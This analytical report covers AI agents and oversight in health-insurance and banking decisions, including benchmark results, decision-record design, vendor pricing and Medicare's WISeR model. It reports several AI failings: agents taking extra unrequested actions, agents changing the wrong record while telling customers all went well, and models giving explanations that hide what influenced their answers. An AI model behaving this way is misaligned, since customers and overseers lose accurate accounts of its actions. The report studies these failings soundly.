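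Satisfaction is also a poor measure because it depends heavily on whether people get the decision they want. In a survey experiment, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that people's fairness ratings depended more on whether they personally got a good outcome than on whether the researchers described the algorithm as strongly biased against particular groups. An insurer that approved every request would probably get excellent ratings, including from patients who didn't need the care. Margaret might think a correct decision to end her stay was unfair, or accept a wrong one because a polite agent explained it well.

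### False comfort or bad design

The best-known case against relying on human oversight is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight expected of them, so the policies offer a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms without answering for the results. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) had found a similar gap in submissions on algorithmic decisions. Many submitters called for human review, but few asked whether existing forms of review would suit such decisions.

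Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks such as writing showed gains. Working together helped when people alone were better than the AI.

Later experiments have given mixed results. The assisted law students were more accurate than the AI alone on six of seven requirements, though this may be due to chance. The physicians in the dermatology experiment were more accurate with the model than without it, but no more accurate than the model alone. *AI Consilium* describes earlier trials in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but did improve their scores on patient-care tasks, though they took longer on those tasks.

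Reviewers' performance varies so much with the conditions that there is good evidence for the argument that bad design is to blame. With a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, even the unassisted law students rejected 8 of 11 cases with the most serious defects, while the court staff had rejected none of the six in their sample. The comparison was not controlled, since the students knew they were in a study and had just had 80 minutes of training, but it suggests that people can do this kind of review well when they have time and know what to look for. Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much people adopted the AI's biases.

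If reviewers' performance depends on time, order, training and the freedom to disagree, as this evidence suggests, then a physician's signature on a denial is weak evidence of an effective review until the insurer shows the conditions in which the physician worked. An insurer may not pay for better conditions, because it would bear the cost of the extra hours and of any additional care approved as a result. Green's criticism therefore applies to a rule that requires only a person's involvement, but it is too pessimistic as a general claim about what reviewers can do.

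Reviewers can also fail by deferring too little to a machine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but patient information that the AI lacked did. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to use the predictions better, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI.

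An insurer could apply this by having software approve the clear requests and a physician decide the rest from the records, without seeing any recommendation. This would be compatible with the Medicare rule that a health professional must review medical refusals, but the physician would lose the search help that made the law students faster. A tool that finds and quotes the relevant pages without recommending an answer might keep most of that benefit, although quotes chosen by software can still steer a reviewer.

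An insurer could test these arrangements on its own staff. UnitedHealth, which has about 122 medical directors for care after a hospital stay, could randomly assign their cases to show the predicted discharge date at the start, only after the physician has recorded a decision, or never. Each group would include planted cases, some where the stay should continue and some where it should end, so that the insurer could count the wrong denials physicians caught and the correct ones they reversed.

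## Tests of customer-service agents and the records they leave

An insurer can give an AI agent the same case twenty times from the same starting point and count how often the agent gets it right, whereas a physician would recognize a planted denial after seeing it once or twice. Since 2024, researchers have run tests like this in simulated shops, airlines, banks and insurance companies. The results concern systems that converse with customers, unlike the evidence on nH Predict and PxDx. How much they matter to Margaret and Tom depends on what real companies let their agents do.

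### What companies let agents do

Some of this AI only advises the staff who serve customers. In July, Bank of America (2026) announced that more than 18,000 employees use EricaAssist, which gives them guidance in under three seconds and shortens the average call by nearly a minute. Because the guidance arrives so quickly, employees have little time to form an opinion before seeing it.

Visa and the software company ServiceNow have a similar arrangement for disputed card payments. According to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*, their tool makes a recommendation to staff but does not resolve disputes. The recommendation is based on the customer's history and sentiment, including how many disputes the customer has filed. That history is weak evidence of who made a particular payment. A bank whose staff simply followed the recommendation could repeat Block's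 mistake of refusing a refund because the customer had paid the same person before.

Other agents carry out decisions. Visa offers banks an assistant for their apps that lets cardholders lock a card during the conversation, so the customer makes the decision. Lorikeet, which sells agents to banks, claims that newer products can place temporary card blocks and open dispute cases, and lists human approval for account closures among the controls a bank should expect. These marketing claims do not establish what any particular bank has authorized. A temporary block carries out the customer's wishes if the customer has lost the card, but it is an adverse decision if the agent imposes it because it has flagged the customer's story as suspicious. The command sent to the bank's system may be identical in both cases.

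Health insurers' public documents give less detail about what agents may do with denied claims. *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, lists processing an insurance claim among the results a customer might pay for, and notes that whether a person takes part can change. "Processing" a claim could mean anything from collecting documents to refusing payment.

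No bank or health insurer appears to have publicly described a conversational agent that restricts accounts or denies claims entirely on its own. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies have no general duty to disclose such agents.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

The best-known tests of customer-service agents are the τ-bench family, which Sierra launched in June 2024. The tester gives the agent a written policy, a set of software tools and a database of invented customers. A second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions about who the customer is and what they want. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it was polite.

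The first version covered an airline and an online shop. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank, τ-Banking, where the agent must find the policy itself by searching 698 documents. Some of these documents mention tools that the agent will need and would not otherwise know about. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze the bank cards in it, but one card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. In another task, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to work out which request to handle first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

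### Results for banking and insurance

In March 2026, the best system that Shi and colleagues tested completed 25.5% of the banking tasks at the first attempt. When they gave the agents all the necessary documents, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so many failures came from misapplying the rules. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. In the newest scores, from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best published score has doubled since March, although the testers may have used different settings.

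An agent with these scores would not necessarily mishandle half of a bank's calls. Many callers want something simpler than the test's tasks, which can take up to 33 tool calls, and Sierra reports that leading models regularly score above 80% in the older airline, retail and telecom tests. Some failures also don't hurt the customer. In about 4% of all failures, agents took customers at their word, for example by crediting disputed payments because the customer wrongly claimed that the bank had approved the disputes.

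Other mistakes would hurt customers. Sierra describes models that completed the requested steps and then took extra ones, such as filing a fraud dispute when the task required only a replacement card. A real bank might then open an investigation that the customer did not want.

The best test data on insurance come from car insurance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents on 507 tasks in five simulated businesses, including 100 tasks at a car insurer. To update a claim, an agent might have to check the policy, ask about the accident and change the right record without altering the customer's coverage. Claude Opus 5 completed 65.8% of the car insurance tasks on a single attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.3% and GPT-6 Astra 46.6%. The average across 14 models was 33.2%, the lowest for any of the five businesses. In some failures, the agent changed the wrong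 record and told the customer that everything had gone well, so the customer would have no way to notice the mistake until it caused trouble.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) contains the tests that most resemble Margaret's case. Inside a simulated health insurer, an agent receives a request for care, looks up the plan's policy, takes the case through nurse and physician review, and issues the decision. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of these tasks and 28.0% of the whole benchmark, which also includes work done by hospitals and care managers. An attempt can fail because of a faulty document as well as a wrong decision, so 41.3% is not the share of requests the agent decided correctly. A Medicare Advantage plan could not legally refuse care this way without a health professional's review.

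### The same case twenty times

A customer normally gets one attempt, but a company handles similar cases thousands of times. Researchers measure an agent's reliability with pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at one task. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, pass^k is *pᵏ*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of succeeding eight times in a row. If two customers bring that agent exactly the same problem, the chance that only one gets the correct result is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

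Agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, both score 90% on single attempts, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. With the first agent, customers with the same problem get different results by chance, and someone who calls back may get a better answer. The second agent is consistent but gets the tenth kind of case wrong every time, much as Bank of America's filter did with PIN withdrawals.

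| Test | Agent's model | Success at one attempt | Success at every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Banking (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 13.4% over 4 attempts, with a different search tool |
| τ-Banking (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% over 4 attempts |
| Five businesses (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% over 20 attempts |
| Five businesses (Li and colleagues) | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% over 20 attempts |
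| Health insurer's reviews (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.3% | 40.0% over 3 attempts |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all 20 attempts at a task only about 0.03% of the time. It did so on almost half the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in the rest. Kimi K3's results depended more on chance. The health-insurance agent was the most consistent, though it was tested over fewer attempts, and it consistently failed more than half of the tasks.

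An employer health plan has a duty to treat similar claimants consistently. To check whether it had met this duty when using an agent, the plan would need results from repeated runs of the same case, broken down by type of case, because the agent's average score would not show how consistent it was. Artificial Analysis reports only one score per model in its banking results, so those results don't show whether the newest models are more dependable than GPT-5.5.

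Buyers should also check that they have the right statistic. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises with the number of attempts. Li and colleagues found that the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.4% of tasks, but in all 20 on only 10.9%.

### What a simulated customer cannot show

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 real people on the airline and shopping tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more details at once, were more polite and rarely complained about mistakes. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for customers played by GPT-4o. A woman calling from a hospital about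 her mother's claim might give her mother's name but not the claim number, and get angry when the agent asked for it a second time.

Repeating a task with the same simulated customer doesn't show whether an agent treats different people equally. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-4o completed shopping tasks for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was almost 19 percentage points among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age range. GPT-4o is an old model and the tasks didn't involve unfreezing accounts, so the gap may not be the same size for current agents at banks. A bank could measure the gap for its own agent by testing it with a varied group of customers.

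The people in both studies were also playing a role, and none of them needed the money for rent or faced a real appeal deadline. A test in which every customer finishes the conversation cannot show how many real customers would give up, misunderstand a deadline or fail to reach a person.

The answer keys can be wrong too. In the original set of 50 airline tasks, 24 had known problems with the grading or the instructions, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Sierra later corrected tasks in the τ-bench family. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) notes that checking the final database can also fail an agent that made the right decision but entered the result in nonstandard terms.

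### Wrong answers and unanswered customers

Evidence from real deployments is older and much less precise. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Customers complained of going in circles without reaching a person, and the bureau warned that a chatbot might not recognize when someone was disputing a transaction. The report relied heavily on complaints and did not estimate how often these problems occurred. Many of those chatbots chose from prepared answers, so the report is now useful mainly as history.

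A newer survey, J.D. Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026), points to the same kinds of request. It found that 28% of people who use bank and credit card apps use virtual assistants. These users are more satisfied overall, but their satisfaction with the assistant drops sharply when they need help with fraud, disputes or other problems. Customers with a fraud problem may be unhappy whoever answers, so the survey does not show that staff would do better. It also does not count customers who tried and failed to reach a person, and no such count seems to exist.

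A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for a chatbot that only explained a rule but got it wrong. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

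The decision does not bind US courts, which could reach a different result over a Medicare deadline. Moffatt proved his case with a screenshot of the conversation, but Margaret's daughter would usually have nothing comparable after a phone call with a voice agent. If the agent told her the wrong deadline, the best evidence would be the company's own recording.

### What a decision record should contain

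Legal duties to keep logs and explain decisions vary, but anyone outside the company who tries to reconstruct a case needs much the same information. The table shows what a bank would have to keep about Tom's frozen account.

| Part of the record | What the bank keeps | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The payment, risk score, account notes and Tom's answers, as they stood at the time | Whether the agent lacked or ignored an important fact |
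| Policy | The version in force and the passages the agent retrieved | Whether the agent applied the right rule |
| Model | The exact version, its instructions and its settings | Whether decisions changed after a software update |
| Tool calls | Every command with its time, result and any error | Who or what placed, lifted or repeated a block |
| Messages | The full conversation and every notice | Whether Tom learned of the freeze and how to challenge it |
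| Human steps | Who could override the decision, what they opened, and what they did | Whether anyone with authority reviewed the case |

Reviewers need a record of which policy pages the agent opened as well as a copy of the policy, because the agent may not have opened the relevant ones. In one set of tests by Shi and colleagues, agents found 57% of the documents they needed when using Claude Opus 4.5 and 28% when using GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode. The system also removed the oldest search results from what the model could see when a conversation grew too long. This was rare, but a reviewer of such a case would need to know which text was still available when the agent acted.

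The final state of an account isn't enough to judge how an agent handled a call. The agent might disclose a customer's balance before checking the caller's identity, then complete the check and leave the account as it should be. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) therefore also grades the order of the agent's actions and whether it disclosed information too early. If nobody specified a check, the benchmark records it as absent rather than passed. Auditors could benefit from doing the same, because a log with no recorded violations may come from a system that didn't check for them.

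The developer may have withdrawn the model version that handled a case by the time the dispute reaches an outside body. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. An insurer that wants to rerun cases would have to secure access to old models in its contract. It must also keep the original outputs, because a second run can end differently even with the same model.

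The record of human review is the easiest part to reduce to a formality. A line reading "approved by supervisor" does not show whether the supervisor had the power to reverse the decision, or whether they opened any of the case material before approving it. In Isabel's case, the record would have to show who or what blocked her the second time that day, and whether that person or system could see what staff had promised her.

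Banks should store information about suspicious-activity reports separately, so that they can give the rest of a record to an outside reviewer. Health insurers need similar control over medical information. A patient could see her own record without giving the agent's vendor permission to use it for other purposes.

### Why a stated reason is not proof

A decision record often contains the model's own explanation. Suppose an agent rejects Tom's dispute of a payment and writes that he confirmed the payment by text. That may be true and sound like a sensible reason, but the agent might have accepted the dispute if Tom had not filed three others that year. A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches what caused the decision.

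In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Later models that write out their reasoning before answering can also leave out what influenced their answers. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Both tests used models that are now old, so the rates may have changed.

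A better test is to change one fact and see whether the decision changes. The bank could run Tom's case 100 times with three earlier disputes and 100 times with none, starting each run from an identical copy of the database. If the agent rejected his claim 60 times in the first group and 20 times in the second, the earlier disputes clearly affected its decisions, even if its explanation didn't mention them. One run of each version would prove little, because the results could differ by chance.

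This test shows how the agent tends to behave, but it cannot establish with certainty what caused Tom's rejection. It also requires access to the agent, which a customer lacks and a court may refuse, as one did with nH Predict's source code. The stated reason is still worth keeping because a reviewer can check it against the file. If the agent wrote that Tom had confirmed the payment and the messages show that he had not, the bank should reverse the decision, and it can do so without knowing how the model works.

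### What automated graders can replace

Nobody can read every conversation that a large bank's agent has, but a company can have another language model grade the transcripts, as some researchers do in their tests. How well this works depends on what that model has to judge.

Automated scoring works poorly as a measure of customers' experience. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations, it rated the agent much more human-like than the participants who had used it did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. Participants also considered 70.6% of the attempts that failed τ-bench's database check successful, and judged a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants were not always right, since someone who receives a refund the policy forbids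 may well call it a success.

Graders can also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues used two language models to check 19,390 messages from simulated customers. Two people then reviewed 120 of the messages. They largely agreed with the models when the models had found a message acceptable, but far less often when the models had reported a problem.

Graders are more useful for narrow tasks that a person can verify quickly, such as finding calls in which a patient objected to a denial but the agent did not record an appeal. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 calls contain this mistake. A grader that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls would flag 900 calls correctly and 1,980 wrongly. Staff would read 2,880 calls instead of 100,000, although fewer than a third of the flagged calls would contain the mistake.

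The grader would miss 100 appeals scattered among 97,120 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 of those conversations would probably contain only about one. Planted conversations would give a faster estimate of the miss rate, provided that some of the callers in them object without using the word "appeal," as Margaret's daughter might.

A grader that reads only the conversation cannot establish whether Margaret still needed nursing care, because that requires her medical records and perhaps an examination nobody has done. It also misses customers who hang up before reaching the agent. A person with the right expertise still has to review a random sample of decisions, including ones the grader approved, and someone has to count abandoned calls from phone records. If a vendor earns a fee for each resolved conversation, someone else should write the grader's instructions and choose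 the planted cases, because the vendor would profit from a grader that failed to flag missed appeals.

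## What outcome-based contracts pay for

When an AI agent fails to record an appeal, its vendor may still earn a fee for a successful conversation, depending on how the contract defines success. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites research in which 76% of large companies buying customer-service software were open to outcome-based pricing, but only 5% had such a contract in July 2026. Most of the public evidence about these contracts comes from vendors' price lists and help pages, which show their general offers. An insurer or bank may have negotiated different terms.

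### Whose success the vendor sells

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* (December 2024) argues that older software companies, which sell a license for each member of a client's staff, lose revenue if their AI agents work so well that the client needs fewer staff. Under outcome-based pricing, Sierra earns money only when its agent completes a task, so it considers its incentives aligned with the client's. Sierra and the client agree in advance on what counts as each outcome. In most cases, Sierra charges nothing if a conversation stays unresolved or the agent escalates it to a person. For simpler work, such as greeting callers and routing them, it may charge by the conversation.

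In mid-2026 Sierra added that this pricing makes the vendor's whole staff focus on delivering the promised result, because the vendor loses clients and profit if the agent fails. It also acknowledged that the pricing only works when the software is highly autonomous and both companies can tell that it produced the result. Denied medical claims are a poor fit for the autonomy requirement, because the law often requires a physician to review the refusal, and an insurer that lets the software act alone may be breaking the law.

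The vendor's client is the insurer or bank, and the person on the phone has no say in the contract. Sierra's examples of outcomes include a completed mortgage application, which the borrower presumably also wants, and a retained subscriber, who may have called to cancel. Processing an insurance claim may or may not give the claimant what they want, since it can end in payment or refusal.

An executive of PenFed Credit Union, quoted by Salesforce, praised this kind of pricing because "we only win when our members win." That may well be true for a member who wants to change an address, but it is harder to apply to Tom, who wants his account back at once while his bank wants to keep it frozen until it has ruled out a scam. The bank may be right to wait, but a vendor that earns a fee when Tom stops asking has no financial interest in finding out whether it is.

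Vendors can reasonably respond that an agent that misleads customers can bring complaints and fines on the client, which might then replace the vendor. Older pricing models also have faults, since a vendor that charges for usage earns more from long or repeated conversations. But the threat of losing a client only works if the client discovers the problem and objects. An insurer may not notice missing appeals, and it saves money when patients do not appeal.

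### When silence counts as a resolution

Vendors rarely wait for a customer to confirm that an agent has helped. Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 for each resolution. If Fin has given an answer and the customer is silent for 24 hours, Intercom assumes that Fin resolved the issue, even if the customer left in frustration. Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It does not charge when a customer ignores a clarifying question, and it normally does not charge when a customer asks for a person.

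The rule about asking for a person has an exception. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a client can have Fin collect information before it transfers a conversation. If the customer asks for a person but then goes silent without providing that information, Intercom still bills the conversation as resolved. For example, Margaret's daughter might ask for a person, be unable to find the claim number, and give up. The insurer would pay for a resolution even though her last request was for a person.

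Salesforce, which has agreed to buy Fin, began selling its own agent by the resolution in July 2026. It announced that it charges nothing if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy." The actual rule is narrower, as one of its executives explained to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the last feedback is not explicitly negative, and the customer does not escalate to a person. A session that reaches a person can still count if the final feedback is explicitly positive. If a customer leaves without giving feedback, Salesforce bills $2 after the session expires, which takes two hours for messages and 10 minutes for a phone call. The executive acknowledged that the company cannot know why someone closed the tab, so the client can be charged for a customer who leaves unhappy without saying so.

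Zendesk has a stricter test. Under the tiers it introduced in May 2026, it waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation to check whether the agent satisfied the request. Conversations that fail this check or that the agent escalates do not count against the client's allowance. In publicly criticizing its competitors, Zendesk gives the example of a customer who asks about the status of a refund and is told only how long refunds usually take. According to Zendesk, other vendors count such a conversation as resolved even though nobody checked whether the company had issued the refund.

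Zendesk's check could catch that mistake, but like any grader limited to the conversation, it cannot determine whether a denial was right. It would also need instructions to flag an agent's failure to mention Margaret's appeal rights.

Decagon's *Resolution-based pricing* describes a model in which the client pays nothing if the agent escalates a case. It acknowledges that a customer may leave mid-chat or receive only part of an answer, and that some vendors may be "predisposed to push issues toward 'resolved'." Decagon suggests satisfaction scores can counter this, although such scores often reflect whether customers got the decision they wanted.

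| Vendor | Price per resolution | How it treats silence after an answer | When it charges nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Resolved after 24 hours | The customer asks for a person, with the exception above, or returns to the same conversation |
| Salesforce | $2 | Resolved when the session expires, after two hours for messages or 10 minutes for calls | The customer's last feedback is negative, or the customer escalates without positive feedback |
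| Zendesk | $1.50, according to Mitchell | Resolved after 72 hours if a language model agrees | The agent escalates, or the conversation fails the model's check |
| Decagon | Negotiated | No standard public rule | The agent escalates |

These waiting periods suit questions about passwords or deliveries. Mitchell notes that many contact centers consider a case resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days. Patients often have much longer to contest a denial, 60 days in most Medicare Advantage cases and at least 180 days in employer plans, so an agent can earn its fee while nearly all of that time remains. Margaret's fast appeal, by contrast, may be due within about a day of the notice, so she could miss the deadline during the 24 hours of silence that earn Intercom a fee.

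Deducting the fee when a customer returns is sensible, but it covers only returns to the original conversation. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked other Fin users whether they had counted customers who later phoned or emailed. Nobody gave a measured rate. One user, whose company handles about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of false resolutions and mostly blamed the customers, some of whom "did not like the correct answer." These reports are informal, and the person who asked was considering selling an auditing service. But the remark shows why a method that works for software support may not suit insurance, where a customer who dislikes the answer often has a legal right to another decision.

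A vendor could bill a phone call as a resolution even though the same call could count as an appeal under Medicare's rules, which let patients ask for an urgent reconsideration orally.

### Intercom's fee for planned handoffs

Until March 2026, Intercom charged only when Fin resolved a conversation without a person. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that the company changed this rule because some clients wanted Fin to collect the facts, look up records and take some action, but their policies and "oversight needs" required a person to confirm the result. Disputed transactions were one example. Under the old rule, Intercom earned nothing for this work, however much time Fin had saved the staff.

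Intercom now charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end in a handoff. Fin could ask Tom which payment he disputes, freeze the card at his request, and pass the file to an investigator, and Intercom would earn as much as if Fin had ended the conversation by itself. This is an improvement for a bank that wants a person to decide every dispute, because the vendor no longer loses its fee when the bank insists on human review.

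Intercom charges the new fee when Fin hands off a conversation because of instructions in a procedure, but not when the handoff follows from the client's general escalation rules, the customer's frustration or an explicit request for a person. An insurer could therefore write "offer to transfer anyone who disagrees with a denial" in a procedure or in the general rules, and would pay for the transfer only if the instruction were in a procedure. A client trying to save $0.99 would put it in the general rules and, probably without intending to, restore Intercom's incentive to avoid the transfer.

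Intercom still reports a "resolution rate," the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, which averaged 67% in March. The new fee does not change how the company calculates that rate, so a manager whose bonus depends on it would still have a reason to discourage handoffs, although the vendor would not.

### A thousand conversations about denials

A hypothetical example shows how much these definitions can change what an insurer pays. Suppose 1,000 customers contact the insurer's AI agent about denied claims. Once they understand the denial, 600 accept it, and the other 400 would contest it if they knew how. The vendor charges $0.99 for each billable conversation under rules like Fin's. The example ignores the monthly fee and the outcomes that fee covers.

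If the agent explains the denials but never mentions appeals, 300 of the 400 customers who disagree stop replying and 100 ask for a person. The vendor bills for 900 conversations. If the agent offers to transfer everyone who disagrees, and the contract pays nothing for transfers, the vendor bills for only 600. If the contract pays for planned handoffs, the vendor can bill for all 1,000, as long as the agent starts each handoff before the customer asks for a person.

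| What the agent does with the 400 | Billable conversations | Vendor's fees | Customers who reach staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions appeals; 300 fall silent and 100 ask for a person | 900 | $891 | 100 |
| Transfers all 400, with no fee for handoffs | 600 | $594 | 400 |
| Transfers all 400 under a planned procedure | 1,000 | $990 | 400 |
| Same procedure, but 100 ask for a person first | 900 | $891 | 400 |

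Without a fee for handoffs, the vendor earns 50% more by leaving out the appeal. The last row covers people who ask for a person at once, as those with a denied claim often do. If 100 of them do so before the procedure begins, the vendor earns $891, the same as if it had said nothing about appeals. In that case, paying for handoffs removes the vendor's reason to hide the appeal but gives it no reason to offer one.

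Under these contract terms, a vendor earns more by offering appeals only if the procedure leads the agent to transfer a larger share of objecting customers than the share who would otherwise have stopped replying. Both shares are 75% in the example. An insurer could estimate them from its own transcripts before it signs.

The example assumes that the vendor decides what the agent says, but an insurer usually has a lot of influence over the agent's instructions and much more money at stake. The vendor's fees differ by $297 between the first two rows, or $0.99 for each of the 300 silent customers. At ten minutes each, the extra transfers would take the insurer's staff 50 hours, and the insurer would also have to pay the claim after any successful appeal. CVS saved an average of about $11,000 on each denied hospital admission, more than ten thousand times the vendor's fee. If an insurer's agent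 never mentions appeals, an investigator should probably examine the insurer's instructions before the vendor's price list.

Even small fees can influence a vendor that handles millions of conversations and tunes its agent to increase revenue. This can suppress appeals without anyone deciding to do so. If engineers test two versions of an answer and keep the one with more resolutions, the version that doesn't mention the appeal may win because it leads to fewer follow-up questions. The vendor also has a reason to prefer answers that end conversations quickly, because it pays for the computing but earns the same fee however long a conversation lasts.

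### How Medicare pays vendors for denials

The stakes are higher when the vendor earns a share of savings, because its income then depends on refusing care. The clearest public example is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which CMS began testing in January 2026 in traditional Medicare, the program the government runs directly. It is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state uses AI and its own clinicians to review requests from doctors and hospitals for selected treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The companies' systems are not known to negotiate with patients in conversation. WISeR does not apply to Medicare Advantage, so it would not affect Margaret.

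According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor may request approval in advance or provide the treatment and have the vendor review the bill before Medicare pays. For requests made in advance, the vendor can earn money only from a denial. CMS starts with a benchmark, the average amount Medicare has been paying for an encounter involving that treatment in the area. It subtracts a share for denials that Medicare's existing contractors would probably have made anyway, based on their denial rate in 2025. The vendor can then receive 25% of the rest, adjusted for quality. The payment is roughly

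*payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q*

where *B* is the benchmark, *d* is the discount for earlier denials, and *q* is the quality multiplier. With an invented benchmark of $1,000, a 10% discount and no quality reduction, a denial would earn the vendor $225. An approval would earn nothing. For bills reviewed after treatment, the vendor earns a similar share of the amount that Medicare would have paid.

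Denying an advance request qualifies for payment only if the doctor does not resubmit it within 120 days and get it approved, and Medicare does not pay the claim after an appeal. This is much fairer than assuming success after 24 hours of silence, but the vendor similarly keeps its share if the doctor gives up, whether the patient didn't need the treatment or the doctor was tired of paperwork.

The vendor must have a licensed clinician review every denial and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss a resubmitted request with a clinician who has relevant expertise. CMS expects vendors to answer within three days, or two days when waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor who has made at least 10 requests and had 90% approved can become exempt from review, which also spares the vendor cases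 that rarely earn it a payment.

Formal appeals are harder to start than resubmissions. A denial issued before treatment can't be appealed through the normal Medicare process. The doctor must provide the treatment and submit a claim, which Medicare will deny, before the doctor or patient can appeal. Someone who can't get the treatment without an assurance of payment therefore can't appeal. A low number of WISeR appeals would be even weaker evidence of correct denials than the low appeal rates in Medicare Advantage.

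### The agency's defense of WISeR

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the payment design discourages improper denials. Vendors bear the cost of every resubmission but can be paid only once per patient and treatment, so they have a reason to decide correctly the first time. They lose their payment if a denial is overturned on appeal. CMS also audits their decisions and can require a plan to correct problems, withhold payment or remove a vendor. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS does not believe that vendors have an incentive to deny requests.

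The cost argument holds when doctors keep resubmitting denied requests. A vendor that wrongly denies a request, reviews it three more times and then approves it earns nothing for four reviews. It would have lost less by approving the request at once. When doctors don't resubmit, a wrong denial earns the vendor a quarter of the benchmark and an approval earns nothing, so the strength of this safeguard depends on how many doctors resubmit. CMS also treats a request made more than 120 days after the first decision as a new one for payment purposes, so the limit of one payment appears to apply to each 120-day period, not to the patient's lifetime.

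The quality adjustment is fairly weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them, reports that low scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce a vendor's payments by only 5% to 10%. A vendor with 1,000 paid denials would recover a 10% reduction by adding 112 denials of the same value that nobody overturned. Removal from the program is a more serious threat, but CMS would have to find the problem first.

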